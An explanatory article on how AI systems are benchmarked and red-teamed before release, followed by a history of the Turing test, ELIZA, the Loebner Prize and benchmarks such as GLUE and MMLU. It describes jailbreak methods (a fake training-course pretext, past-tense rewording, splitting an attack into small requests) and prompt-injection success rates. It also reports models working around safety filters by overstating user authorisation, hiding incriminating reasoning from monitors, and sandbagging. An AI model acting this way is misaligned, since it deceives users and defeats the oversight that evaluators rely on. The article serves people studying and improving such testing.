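# Benchmarks, Red-Teaming and Adversarial Testing of AI Systems Before Release

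## What the tests are and what they are meant to show

Developers test an AI system after training it and before releasing it to the public. Some tests measure what the system can do. In others, people and programs attack the system to see how it fails. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Developers offer them as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents that can also run commands, open files or click through web pages on a user's behalf. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, observes that companies and governments now base some highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests, and that the tests have become harder to run reliably.

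The best-known earlier test of a machine by conversation is the Turing test, based on an imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A human judge questions hidden participants in writing and tries to tell the machine from the person. A developer preparing to release a chatbot has more questions to answer, and no single test covers them all.

### One chatbot, from training to release

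Wren is a hypothetical chatbot. Its developer has finished training it and wants to release it as a public assistant that can chat, write code and read a user's email. Wren's numbers are also invented, but the testing procedure is close to what the large developers do.

The team starts with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One of the benchmarks for Wren has 500 programming problems. For each problem, Wren receives faulty code and a description of the fault, and writes a repair. A program then runs the repaired code to check whether it works. Wren solves 410 of the problems, or 82%, compared with 71% for the company's previous model. Free-text answers are harder to mark, and another language model often marks them. According to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,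 Evaluation and Science, the advantages of this method are that it can handle large numbers of answers and treats different models alike.

Some benchmarks cover things the company would rather Wren were bad at, such as laboratory work with dangerous viruses. These tests are meant to measure capability, which is what a system can do when testers prompt it well, equip it properly and get it to try. Wren has been trained to decline dangerous requests, so on the first run it declines most of the virology questions and scores 9%, which reflects its refusals more than its knowledge. The team repeats the run on a version of Wren without the refusal training, adds a search tool and allows more computing time per question. The score rises to 48%. Drawing out a system's full capability in this way is called elicitation.

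Test scores can understate what a model is able to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published in September with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, says that refusals lowered the results of several biology tests, so the testers took some scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without those safeguards. Simply telling a model to keep going can also raise its score. One of Anthropic's tests measures progress from a browser bug to a working attack in 16 steps. Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt, and 12.61 when the testing software told it to keep trying each time it gave up early.

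Next the company brings in people to attack Wren. Adversarial testing uses inputs or situations chosen to make a system fail. Red-teaming is its freest form, in which people or programs act as attackers and look for failures wherever they like. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes evaluations, which measure whether a system behaves as its makers intend, from red-teaming, which probes it with hostile, abusive or unexpected inputs.

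Wren's red team attacks its safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing a capable system and to stop the system itself from causing harm. Wren has two safeguards, refusal training and a filter, which is a separate program that checks each conversation and blocks dangerous ones. (Layered safeguards are standard. OpenAI combines trained refusals, filters around the model and a later search for abuse for GPT-6 Astra.) On the third day, a red-teamer finds that Wren refuses to write an email impersonating a bank but will write it if she says it is for a staff training course. A prompt that gets around safeguards is called a jailbreak. The team records the prompt and retrains Wren.

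Human testers are slow, so the company also uses a program to attack Wren. Anthropic's in-house attacker is an example of such a program. It is a language model instructed to imitate a human red-teamer, and it can call the target up to 400 times. It gets feedback on which of its requests the safeguards blocked, and it can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try another approach. An automatic check then confirms whether the attack reached its goal. Wren's attacker succeeds in 12 of 1,000 attempts, so the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the testers were looking for, is 1.2%.

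An attack success rate means little without the number of tries behind it. The security company Gray Swan tested several models against 1,804 attacks from its public red-teaming competitions. All were prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in an email or a web page to try to make an agent obey them. Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. If every try had the same chance *p* and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For the older Claude Fable 5, where single tries succeeded 0.6% of the time, the formula predicts 8.6% after fifteen tries, but the measured figure was 6.5%. One would expect such a shortfall if the weak spots cluster, because repeated tries would then mostly succeed where a first try might have succeeded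 anyway. Fable 5.1's weak spots did cluster, with a success rate after fifteen tries of 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen and 0.3% in coding.

The team writes a report with the scores, the holes the red team found and the repairs. Managers then decide whether to release Wren, hold it back or release it with conditions. Wren's virology score is above a limit the company set in advance, so the public gets Wren with the filter on, and only laboratories the company has vetted get it without the filter. Anthropic has split a real release in this way. Its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

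### Four claims in one word

Wren's developer would now like to announce that Wren is trustworthy. The word covers at least four claims:

1. Wren can do a useful task.
2. Wren cannot do a dangerous one.
3. Wren's safeguards hold against people who attack them.
4. Wren will behave well in ordinary use when nobody is checking.

A developer can have good evidence for any one of these and next to none for the others.

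A high score on useful work doesn't show that a model is safe, and is often a reason to worry, because dangerous work may require the same skill. For example, repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly released. It was also OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

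Strong safeguards do not make a model incapable. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working attack on an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1, the same model behind stronger safeguards, and did not get a complete working attack from it alone. The two sets of tasks were different, so the results are not exactly comparable. But the 74 hours of testing do not show that the underlying model lacks the skill, which would matter a good deal if someone stole the weights or found a way past the filter.

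Resisting attackers is also different from behaving well in ordinary use. While monitoring its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to finish the user's task and no attacker was present, so a test of resistance to attack would have been unlikely to find such cases.

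The claim about ordinary use concerns propensity, which is what a system tends to do when nothing forces it either way. A model can have a capability without the matching propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a biological weapon but refrains. Usefulness is a poor guide to propensity. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards dangerous actions, the correlation between general ability and safety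 was about 0.10, so one accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the other. The figure may have changed since 2025, but the warning against inferring good behaviour from a capability score does not depend on its exact size.

Propensity is also the hardest of these to test, partly because realistic tests are difficult to build, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). A more basic problem is that a model may recognise a test. The evidence can also be mixed, as it is for GPT-6 Astra. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI also found it less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning, which is one of the ways monitors check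 a model's behaviour, became less effective.

### Finding a failure and finding none

The bank email that the red-teamer got out of Wren proves that at least one input can make that version of Wren write it. Anyone who doubts this can run the input again, perhaps a few times, since language models answer with some randomness. The email does not show how often ordinary users would run into the problem.

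The developer would like to say afterwards that no input makes Wren write such an email. A single example can prove that such an input exists, but testing could prove that none exists only by trying every input, which nobody can do. If a model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible messages of only twenty pieces.

A clean result therefore means only that a particular group of people, with a particular level of access, searched for a certain time and found nothing. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low. They mention research in which rewording a harmful request, for instance into the past tense, got it past a model's safety training. A red team that never tried the past tense could have found no problems with the same model. The outcome can also change significantly depending on who is on the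 red team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and whether the model has tools. A clean result is still evidence, and seventy-four hours of failed attacks by skilled people is better evidence than two hours would be, though how much better is partly a matter of statistics.

Of the four claims, only the one about usefulness can be settled by a reassuring result. If Wren repairs 410 programs, it can repair programs of that sort. With dangerous tasks, only the alarming result is conclusive. Answering the virology questions shows that Wren can answer them, but if it fails, it may lack the knowledge, the testers may have elicited it poorly, or it may have held back, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. The claims about safeguards and ordinary behaviour have the same difficulty, since both are claims that something never, or hardly ever,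 happens.

People can disagree about what a reported break shows. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one showed the model finding and patching a flaw, which its rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into small, individually permissible requests and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Six of those sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models would have produced comparable results unaided, which would make the breaks minor. A sceptic could answer that a patient criminal would also split up an attack this way, and that the company selling the model decides what counts as a break.

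Anthropic distinguishes between finding no serious jailbreak in Fable 5.1 and showing that none exists. It reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, meaning one that is easy to find and use, works across many tasks and adds a great deal to what an attacker could already do, but it does not expect its filters to be perfectly robust. For the biological safeguards, it also runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and keeps measures ready for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

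## The Turing test and its critics, 1950 to 2007

By 1950 a few electronic computers were working, and people had begun to argue over whether a machine could think. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", he wrote, one might as well settle it with an opinion poll. He asked instead whether a computer could do well at a guessing game, a question that an experiment could answer.

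### The imitation game

The game begins with three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must decide, without abstaining, which is the man and which is the woman. The interrogator sends them questions and gets typed answers, so voices give no clue. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and if asked about his hair, he might describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help, but she gains nothing by insisting that she is the real woman, since the man can type the same thing.

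Turing then replaced the man with a computer and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as when the man played. In the now-standard version, the other hidden player is a person of either sex, and the interrogator must identify the machine.

Because the conversation is typed, the interrogator can't judge the players by looks or voice but can ask about almost any subject. In one of Turing's sample questions, the hidden player is asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and declines, saying it never could write poetry. Another question asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says elsewhere in the paper that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine.

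Turing counted success in the game in a machine's favour but did not count failure against it, since a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and play badly for that reason. He conceded that this was a strong objection to the game, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play well.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from this prediction and treats the percentage and the five minutes as adjustable, though many readers have since taken his figure as the pass mark. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that Turing fixed neither the length of the game nor the number of rounds, and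 describes three rival ways of scoring it. One uses the 70 per cent figure. Another requires the machine to persuade interrogators that it is the human more often than chance. A third compares the interrogators' mistakes with those they make when a man imitates a woman. A machine that passed for the human in 35 per cent of games would succeed by the first rule and fail by the second.

Turing changed the format in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. A jury now questions one hidden player at a time, who may be a machine or a person, and the machine passes only if its pretence is "reasonably convincing". Each jury has to judge many times and must sometimes get a real person. Otherwise, Turing said, jurors could answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking about it. The jurors could ask anything, and the machine could use tricks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself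 Said About the Imitation Game*, he declined to define thinking and expected it to take at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. That is a harder feat than misleading three average interrogators in ten for five minutes, so it need not contradict the earlier forecast. (Language models passed a controlled version of the game in an experiment published in 2025.)

### ELIZA and the judges

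The result of such a game depends on the judges as well as the machine. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that showed this. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how keywords in the user's sentence triggered rules for taking the sentence apart and making a reply out of the pieces. In its most famous role, the program imitated a psychiatrist. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so a user who typed that her father was afraid of everybody would get a stock question about her father. It exchanged "you" and "me", which let it turn a complaint into a question. It also stored sentences containing "my" and returned to one of them when a later remark held no keyword. If all of that failed, it chose from a list of replies that would fit almost anything.

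In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block recalled in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that Weizenbaum's secretary had asked her boss to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. People who set out to explore what ELIZA could do usually saw through it quickly, but nobody had asked the secretary to look for a machine, as the judge does in Turing's game. Her request shows how easily a person can treat a program as somebody to confide in.

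Suspicious experts could be fooled too. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote a program, Parry, that imitated a paranoid patient. In 1972 he and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with Parry and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber (1994) gives the usual explanation that paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, so a program that did the same looked authentic. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, a model of an autistic patient that never replied, and pointed out that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

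### A machine that looks up its replies

Block thought it silly that whether a machine thinks should depend on how gullible its judges are. Judges could also wrongly reject a thinking machine because they recognised its machine-like style. For the sake of argument, he therefore granted the test's defenders an exact definition of a sensible reply, so that no judge was needed. He argued that even then a machine could give sensible replies without fail and have no intelligence.

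One good conversation would prove little, because what matters is the general capacity to reply sensibly to anything the interrogator might ask, including questions that never come up. A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random could, by luck, produce an hour of excellent answers without having that capacity. Conversely, a person who plays stupid still has it, just as a model that holds back on a virology test still has the knowledge.

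Block's machine has this capacity. Its programmers write down every exchange that two people could type in an hour. The list is unimaginably long but finite, because a person can type only so much in that time. They keep only the exchanges in which the second party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored exchanges that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds exchanges that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the full hour.

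Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it there. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Anyone who learns how the man does it stops being impressed, although his moves are as good as before. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system, so no test of behaviour alone can determine whether it is intelligent.

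The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block roughly estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a larger figure, Drew McDermott's calculation of about 10^22278 branching points for fifty exchanges.) Turing and the mathematician Max Newman had discussed a similar idea in the 1952 broadcast, remarking that such a search might take thousands of millions of years. Block replied that the machine only needed to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to defeat such a claim. If defenders of the test added that an intelligent system must not rely on such an enormous store, they would be setting a condition on its internal workings and so conceding Block's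 point.

Some philosophers do not share Block's intuition that his machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. It does process information, however inefficiently, and one could say that this, together with its behaviour, makes it intelligent to some degree. But most of the debate has been about what follows if Block is right about the machine.

### The test as an interactive proof

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore cannot logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that the guarantee needs to be weakened only very slightly to avoid this objection.

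The argument borrows the idea of an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced into computer science in 1985. A verifier puts random challenges to a prover instead of checking a proof line by line, and the prover is very unlikely to meet them all unless the claim is true. Shieber's example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The prover claims that two large graphs differ in structure, and the verifier has no practical way of checking this herself. She secretly picks one graph, shuffles its points and asks the prover which one she picked. If the structures differ, a prover with enough computing power can tell. If they are the same, the shuffled graph matches both and the prover has to guess. Guessing succeeds half the time in one round, but only about once in a million attempts over twenty rounds.

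Shieber applies this to conversation. A machine counts as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. Requiring all of them would be unfair, since people don't manage that either. To estimate the machine's share, the interrogator picks *k* conversations at random and passes the machine if it replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. The chance that a machine without the capacity will pass is less than e^(−*k*/16), or about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. More generally, if the required share of conversations is *a* and the pass mark is *b*, the bound is e^(−*ck*), where *c* = (*b* − *a*)²/(2(1 − *a*)). A narrower gap between *a* and *b* requires more conversations, but the error still shrinks exponentially. The chance of wrongly failing a capable player shrinks in the same way.

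This rules out the monkey but not yet Block's machine, which does have the capacity, so Shieber turns to the machine's size. A machine that relies on memorised replies needs one for everything an interrogator might type. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible texts. There are about 2^*n* texts of *n* characters, or around a million for twenty characters and more than 10^30 for a hundred. Nobody can know in advance which hundred conversations the interrogator will hold, so the machine cannot store replies for only those. The sampling argument has already established that it can handle at least half of all possible conversations, and that half also grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

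Shieber deliberately overestimates how much any machine could store. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres in the accessible universe and gets 10^184 bits, which he increases to 10^200 to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is roughly 670, so a lookup machine the size of the universe would run out of stored replies after about 670 characters of questioning, or some 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10^1000 times as much, 800 words would be enough to exhaust it. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case his machine's tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber answers with the holographic principle from physics, which limits the information in a region according to its surface area, however finely matter divides.

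The result is statistical because luck can never be ruled out completely, and it depends on the laws of physics as well as logic. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails to show that passing the test is insufficient for intelligence. He does not claim to have shown that passing is sufficient, and he leaves open that some other argument might show it is not.

Block described two possible counterexamples to Shieber's argument. One is a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. It would not need an exponentially large store, and Block thought it would not be intelligent. The other is a hybrid that combines a small collection of stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks, and it might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops paying attention. The hybrid is probably the harder case for Shieber in practice, because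 the judge decides whether its evasions count as sensible replies, and judges had been generous to ELIZA.

The error figures also assume that the interrogator samples evenly and independently from all possible conversations. An interrogator who adapts skillfully to earlier answers may do better than random sampling. One who keeps to subjects the machine handles well learns almost nothing about the rest, though the transcript may impress an outsider. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and says the only way to be sure a demonstration isn't cooked is to ask the questions oneself. A developer who takes Wren's programming score as evidence about other programs is making the same kind of inference and should have the same concern about who chose the problems.

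### The first Loebner competition

Sixteen years before Shieber published this defence, he was one of the referees at a real contest. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, had put up a prize, and on 8 November 1991 the Computer Museum in Boston hosted what the organisers called the first actual Turing test. They knew that no program of the day could survive free questioning, so they gave each hidden player a single topic, told the judges to stay on it, and forbade "trickery or guile". They recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computers.

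Ten judges were supposed to question six programs and four people for about fifteen minutes each. Equipment failures removed two of the people, and press deadlines cut the conversations to about seven minutes. Each judge ranked the eight players from least to most human and drew a line between the computers and the humans. The two people ranked highest on average, but the judges placed programs on the human side of the line eight times out of a possible sixty. Five of those placements went to Joseph Weintraub's program, which won the $1,500 prize. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

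Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic. In practice this meant nonsense, so his program stayed on topic even when its replies didn't follow from the conversation. Shieber thought this was an elegant use of a loophole and that Weintraub deserved to win. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The rule against trickery prohibited both.

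Shieber also objected to the contest itself. The organisers had restricted the subject of conversation without narrowing the task, and the restriction was hard to define. A judge talking about Washington could presumably ask whether the city had a zoo, but the referees could not agree on whether a question about marmosets in that zoo was still about Washington. The restriction also invalidated the reasoning behind Turing's game, which depended on the interrogator's freedom to ask anything. Shieber could find no scientific purpose that the contest served better than other uses of the money would have.

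Shieber also thought that the Loebner Prize had come too early, and compared it with a successful one. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. The science was already in place but hardly anyone was working on the problem, and a team won the prize in 1977. Shieber imagined a similar prize in Leonardo da Vinci's time, awarded every year for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner would have springs on his shoes, and the next year's contestants would build bigger springs, because a year is too short to invent the wing. At the second Loebner competition, in 1992, Weintraub's program won again.

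### Why researchers measured something else

The comparison with springs largely explains why AI researchers did not use the imitation game to track their progress. The game was so difficult that years of useful work on grammar or speech might not improve a program's result at all, while simple tricks could improve it at once. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that the game could detect only complete success. They added that when judges find no difference between machine and human, one can always ask whether they looked hard enough. The same doubt applies when a red team reports no failures. Proudfoot responds to the all-or-nothing objection by suggesting that organisers could adjust the game's difficulty, for instance by using a child as the human player, but she says that nobody knows whether this would help researchers get from simple chatbots to human-level AI.

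The game also rewards human quirks that may have nothing to do with intelligence or usefulness. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French proposed asking the players to rate made-up words, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal. He expected people who had grown up in the same culture to give similar answers, and machines to be identifiable by theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether people would agree so closely. But if French was right, a developer who wanted to win would have had to spend time on rating such names, even if the program was meant for a task that doesn't require it, such as retrieving records from a database.

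Researchers in language processing preferred limited, practical tasks, such as answering database queries or transcribing speech. They could score the results without asking the public for its impressions, and they could make a task a little harder once systems had mastered it. These tests were forerunners of the benchmarks the field later adopted. Shieber preferred them to the Loebner contest but thought they were susceptible to the same problem. At the annual Message Understanding Conferences, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, he saw entrants moving away from sophisticated language processing and towards keyword-spotting and template-matching because those methods did well on the test.

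## Benchmarks become routine and adversarial examples expose them, 1980s to 2022

The DARPA conferences that Shieber criticised grew out of a long shortage of funding. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, accused researchers in speech recognition and machine translation of falling for glamorous theories that did not work, and American funding largely stopped. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Charles Wayne of DARPA with reviving it in the mid-1980s. Wayne's programme emphasised evaluation, and Church thinks no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

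In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), older researchers described how the field worked before that. They recalled "patient money" from DARPA, which didn't require results, and a community so small that everybody knew everybody. Researchers demonstrated toy systems, and their colleagues judged each system by how much it surprised them. Such a demonstration could easily be one of Shieber's "cooked demos".

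*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the replacement, the common task framework, to Wayne and to Frederick Jelinek of IBM. In this framework, a funder sets one narrow problem, such as transcribing speech. Competing groups train their systems on the same data, then run them on test data whose answers they have not seen, so anyone can compare the scores. Parts of the idea were older. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and computer buyers already used standard programs, called benchmarks, to compare machines.

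### The speech tests of March 1987

*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for an early round of speech recognition tests. Texas Instruments had recorded people reading from a set of 2,200 sentences, mostly about ships, and about half of the recordings were for training. The National Bureau of Standards, the government laboratory where Pallett worked, chose test recordings from the other half and sent them to the two contractors, the company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University, in the last week of February. The organisers had planned to use 1,200 recordings for each type of system but cut this to 100, partly because the computers took so long to process them. For systems meant to understand any speaker, ten people supplied ten sentences each.

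Even counting words required rules. "Hong Kong" counted as one word, "Bering Strait" as two, and the date 1987 as three. A sentence was correct only if the system got every word right and added none. The organisers also had visitors read thirty sentences each aloud at the contractors' sites, as in a real demonstration. In half an hour the systems got through three to five.

Secrecy was poor because both contractors had the full list of 2,200 sentences, including the ones in the test. Some of their grammars (the rules about which words can follow which) matched that list. Each contractor could also score its own results with its own software. Pallett banned tuning a system on the test recordings but allowed so many exceptions for experiments that, as he admitted, extensive reuse would amount to training on the test.

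Speech researchers came to rely on the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. As error rates fell, programme managers moved to harder material, such as newspaper articles read aloud. DARPA also paid for TIMIT, a speech benchmark that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls influential.

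The method spread to the rest of machine learning. From 2010 to 2017 researchers held a yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which programs had to name the object in each picture. AlexNet, which competed in 2012, was a neural network, a program with a very large number of weights that are adjusted by training on examples. It did so well that *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the field's shift to neural networks from that result. Scoring systems on shared data is now the main way machine-learning researchers evaluate their work.

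### How a benchmark is built

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine English tasks into a benchmark called the General Language Understanding Evaluation (*GLUE*). One task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, another is to judge whether a film review is favourable, and several involve judging whether one sentence follows from another.

GLUE's builders took their test items from existing datasets that researchers already found hard and interesting. For its successor, *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) put out a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but systems at the time could not. The MMLU benchmark, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects.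 Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam.

Each item also needs an agreed answer. Exam questions usually come with one, but for many language tasks people have to supply it, and they disagree. For one SuperGLUE task, which involves judging how committed a speaker is to the truth of a clause, the builders used only items on which more than 80% of the judgements agreed. Builders usually have people take the finished test as well, for comparison with the machines, and the human score depends heavily on who takes it. On MMLU, crowdworkers without special training got 34.5%, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get 89.8%, a figure based partly on educated guesses.

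Next the builders divide the items into three portions. Developers can train a system on one and use another to choose between versions of it. The third is the test set, and its answers should stay secret because a system that has memorised them can score well without having the skill. For four of GLUE's tasks, nobody had ever published the test answers. Developers uploaded their system's predictions to a website, which returned a score. A developer could still work out answers by changing one, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose, so SuperGLUE limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month. MMLU's builders put the whole test online, which later made it hard to rule out contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

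Benchmark designers also have to choose the scoring rule, or metric, carefully. In one GLUE task, a system has to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and 63% of the pairs do not. A program that always answered "no" would be right 63% of the time without reading anything. GLUE therefore also reports a measure called F1 for this task, which would be zero for such a program because it never finds a matching pair. On another task, about what a pronoun refers to, none of the systems tested in 2018 did better than a program that always gives the most common answer.

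### From raw answers to a score

A small invented benchmark shows the arithmetic. It has ten yes-or-no questions and four questions that a system must answer by copying words from a passage. A system called Heron gets eight of the yes-or-no questions right, which gives it 80 on that task. These are its copied answers:

| Correct answer | Heron's answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 1912 | 1 | 1.00 |
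| Ada Lovelace | Lovelace | 0 | 0.67 |
| copper and tin | tin | 0 | 0.50 |
| Norway | Sweden | 0 | 0.00 |

Exact match rewards only a perfect answer, whereas F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the system found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

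For "Lovelace", precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Over the four questions, Heron averages 25 on exact match and 54.2 on F1, both on a scale of 100. GLUE averages the metrics within each task and then averages the tasks. Averaging 25 and 54.2 gives Heron 39.6 for copying, and averaging that with its 80 for the yes-or-no questions gives an overall score of 59.8.

A rival system, Plover, gets only six of the ten yes-or-no questions right. It copies three of the four answers perfectly and gets the fourth completely wrong. Its task scores of 60 and 75 average 67.5, which puts it at the top of the ranking, although both systems answered nine of the fourteen questions perfectly. Plover wins because the four copied answers count for as much as the ten yes-or-no questions. SuperGLUE also weights its tasks equally, and Wang and colleagues say they had no fair way of choosing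 other weights. Plover's 60 on the yes-or-no questions is also unimpressive, since someone tossing a coin would get six or more out of ten right 38% of the time.

### Why people wanted a single number

Funders could use a score to check whether their money was producing anything. One of the researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* recalled that after Anthony Tether took over DARPA in 2001, its attitude became "show me the metrics". Government buyers, who have to treat competing suppliers fairly, could also use standard tests to compare them.

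Benchmarks let researchers work faster. Someone with the data and a scoring program can change a system in the morning and find out by the afternoon whether it improved. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports that this steady improvement was a major benefit of DARPA's speech evaluations, and that clear tasks also made it easier for newcomers to join the field. A newcomer with a good score had less need of connections. Companies also gained publicity from benchmarks. OpenAI and Google, for example, used GLUE to showcase their influential language models, GPT and BERT.

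### Benchmarks wear out

The best system GLUE's builders tried in 2018 scored 70.0. GPT then reached 72.8 and BERT 80.2, and by early July 2019 the best score was 88.4, above the 87.1 scored by people without special training. The new systems were first trained on huge amounts of ordinary text and then adapted to each task, much as GLUE's builders had hoped. Little more than a year after GLUE appeared, Wang and colleagues judged it no longer suitable for measuring progress and offered SuperGLUE instead.

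The GLUE score of 88.4 did not mean that machines now understood English better than people. GLUE also had a separate set of sentence pairs for diagnosing errors, written to test particular points of logic and grammar. Systems scored 0.42 on this set and people scored 0.80, where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect score is 1. The systems did no better than chance, or worse, on some constructions, and the ranking did not show this.

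SuperGLUE's builders scored 71.5 with their best system, compared with 89.8 for people, and expected the gap to be hard to close. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that the gap had essentially closed about a year after the benchmark's release. They concluded that such tests missed important parts of language understanding, and built MMLU to cover what people learn in school, at university and in the professions.

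"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" traced the idea of testing models on free-form writing back to Turing, but its benchmark, MMLU, used multiple-choice questions because free text was notoriously hard to score. With four options per question, a program could mark the answers, and guessing would score 25%. In 2020, three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near that level, while the largest scored 43.9%. The largest model's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It could explain the order of operations in arithmetic but still get a simple sum wrong by ignoring it. Its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. The best models now score above 90% on MMLU, so the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer tells the best systems apart.

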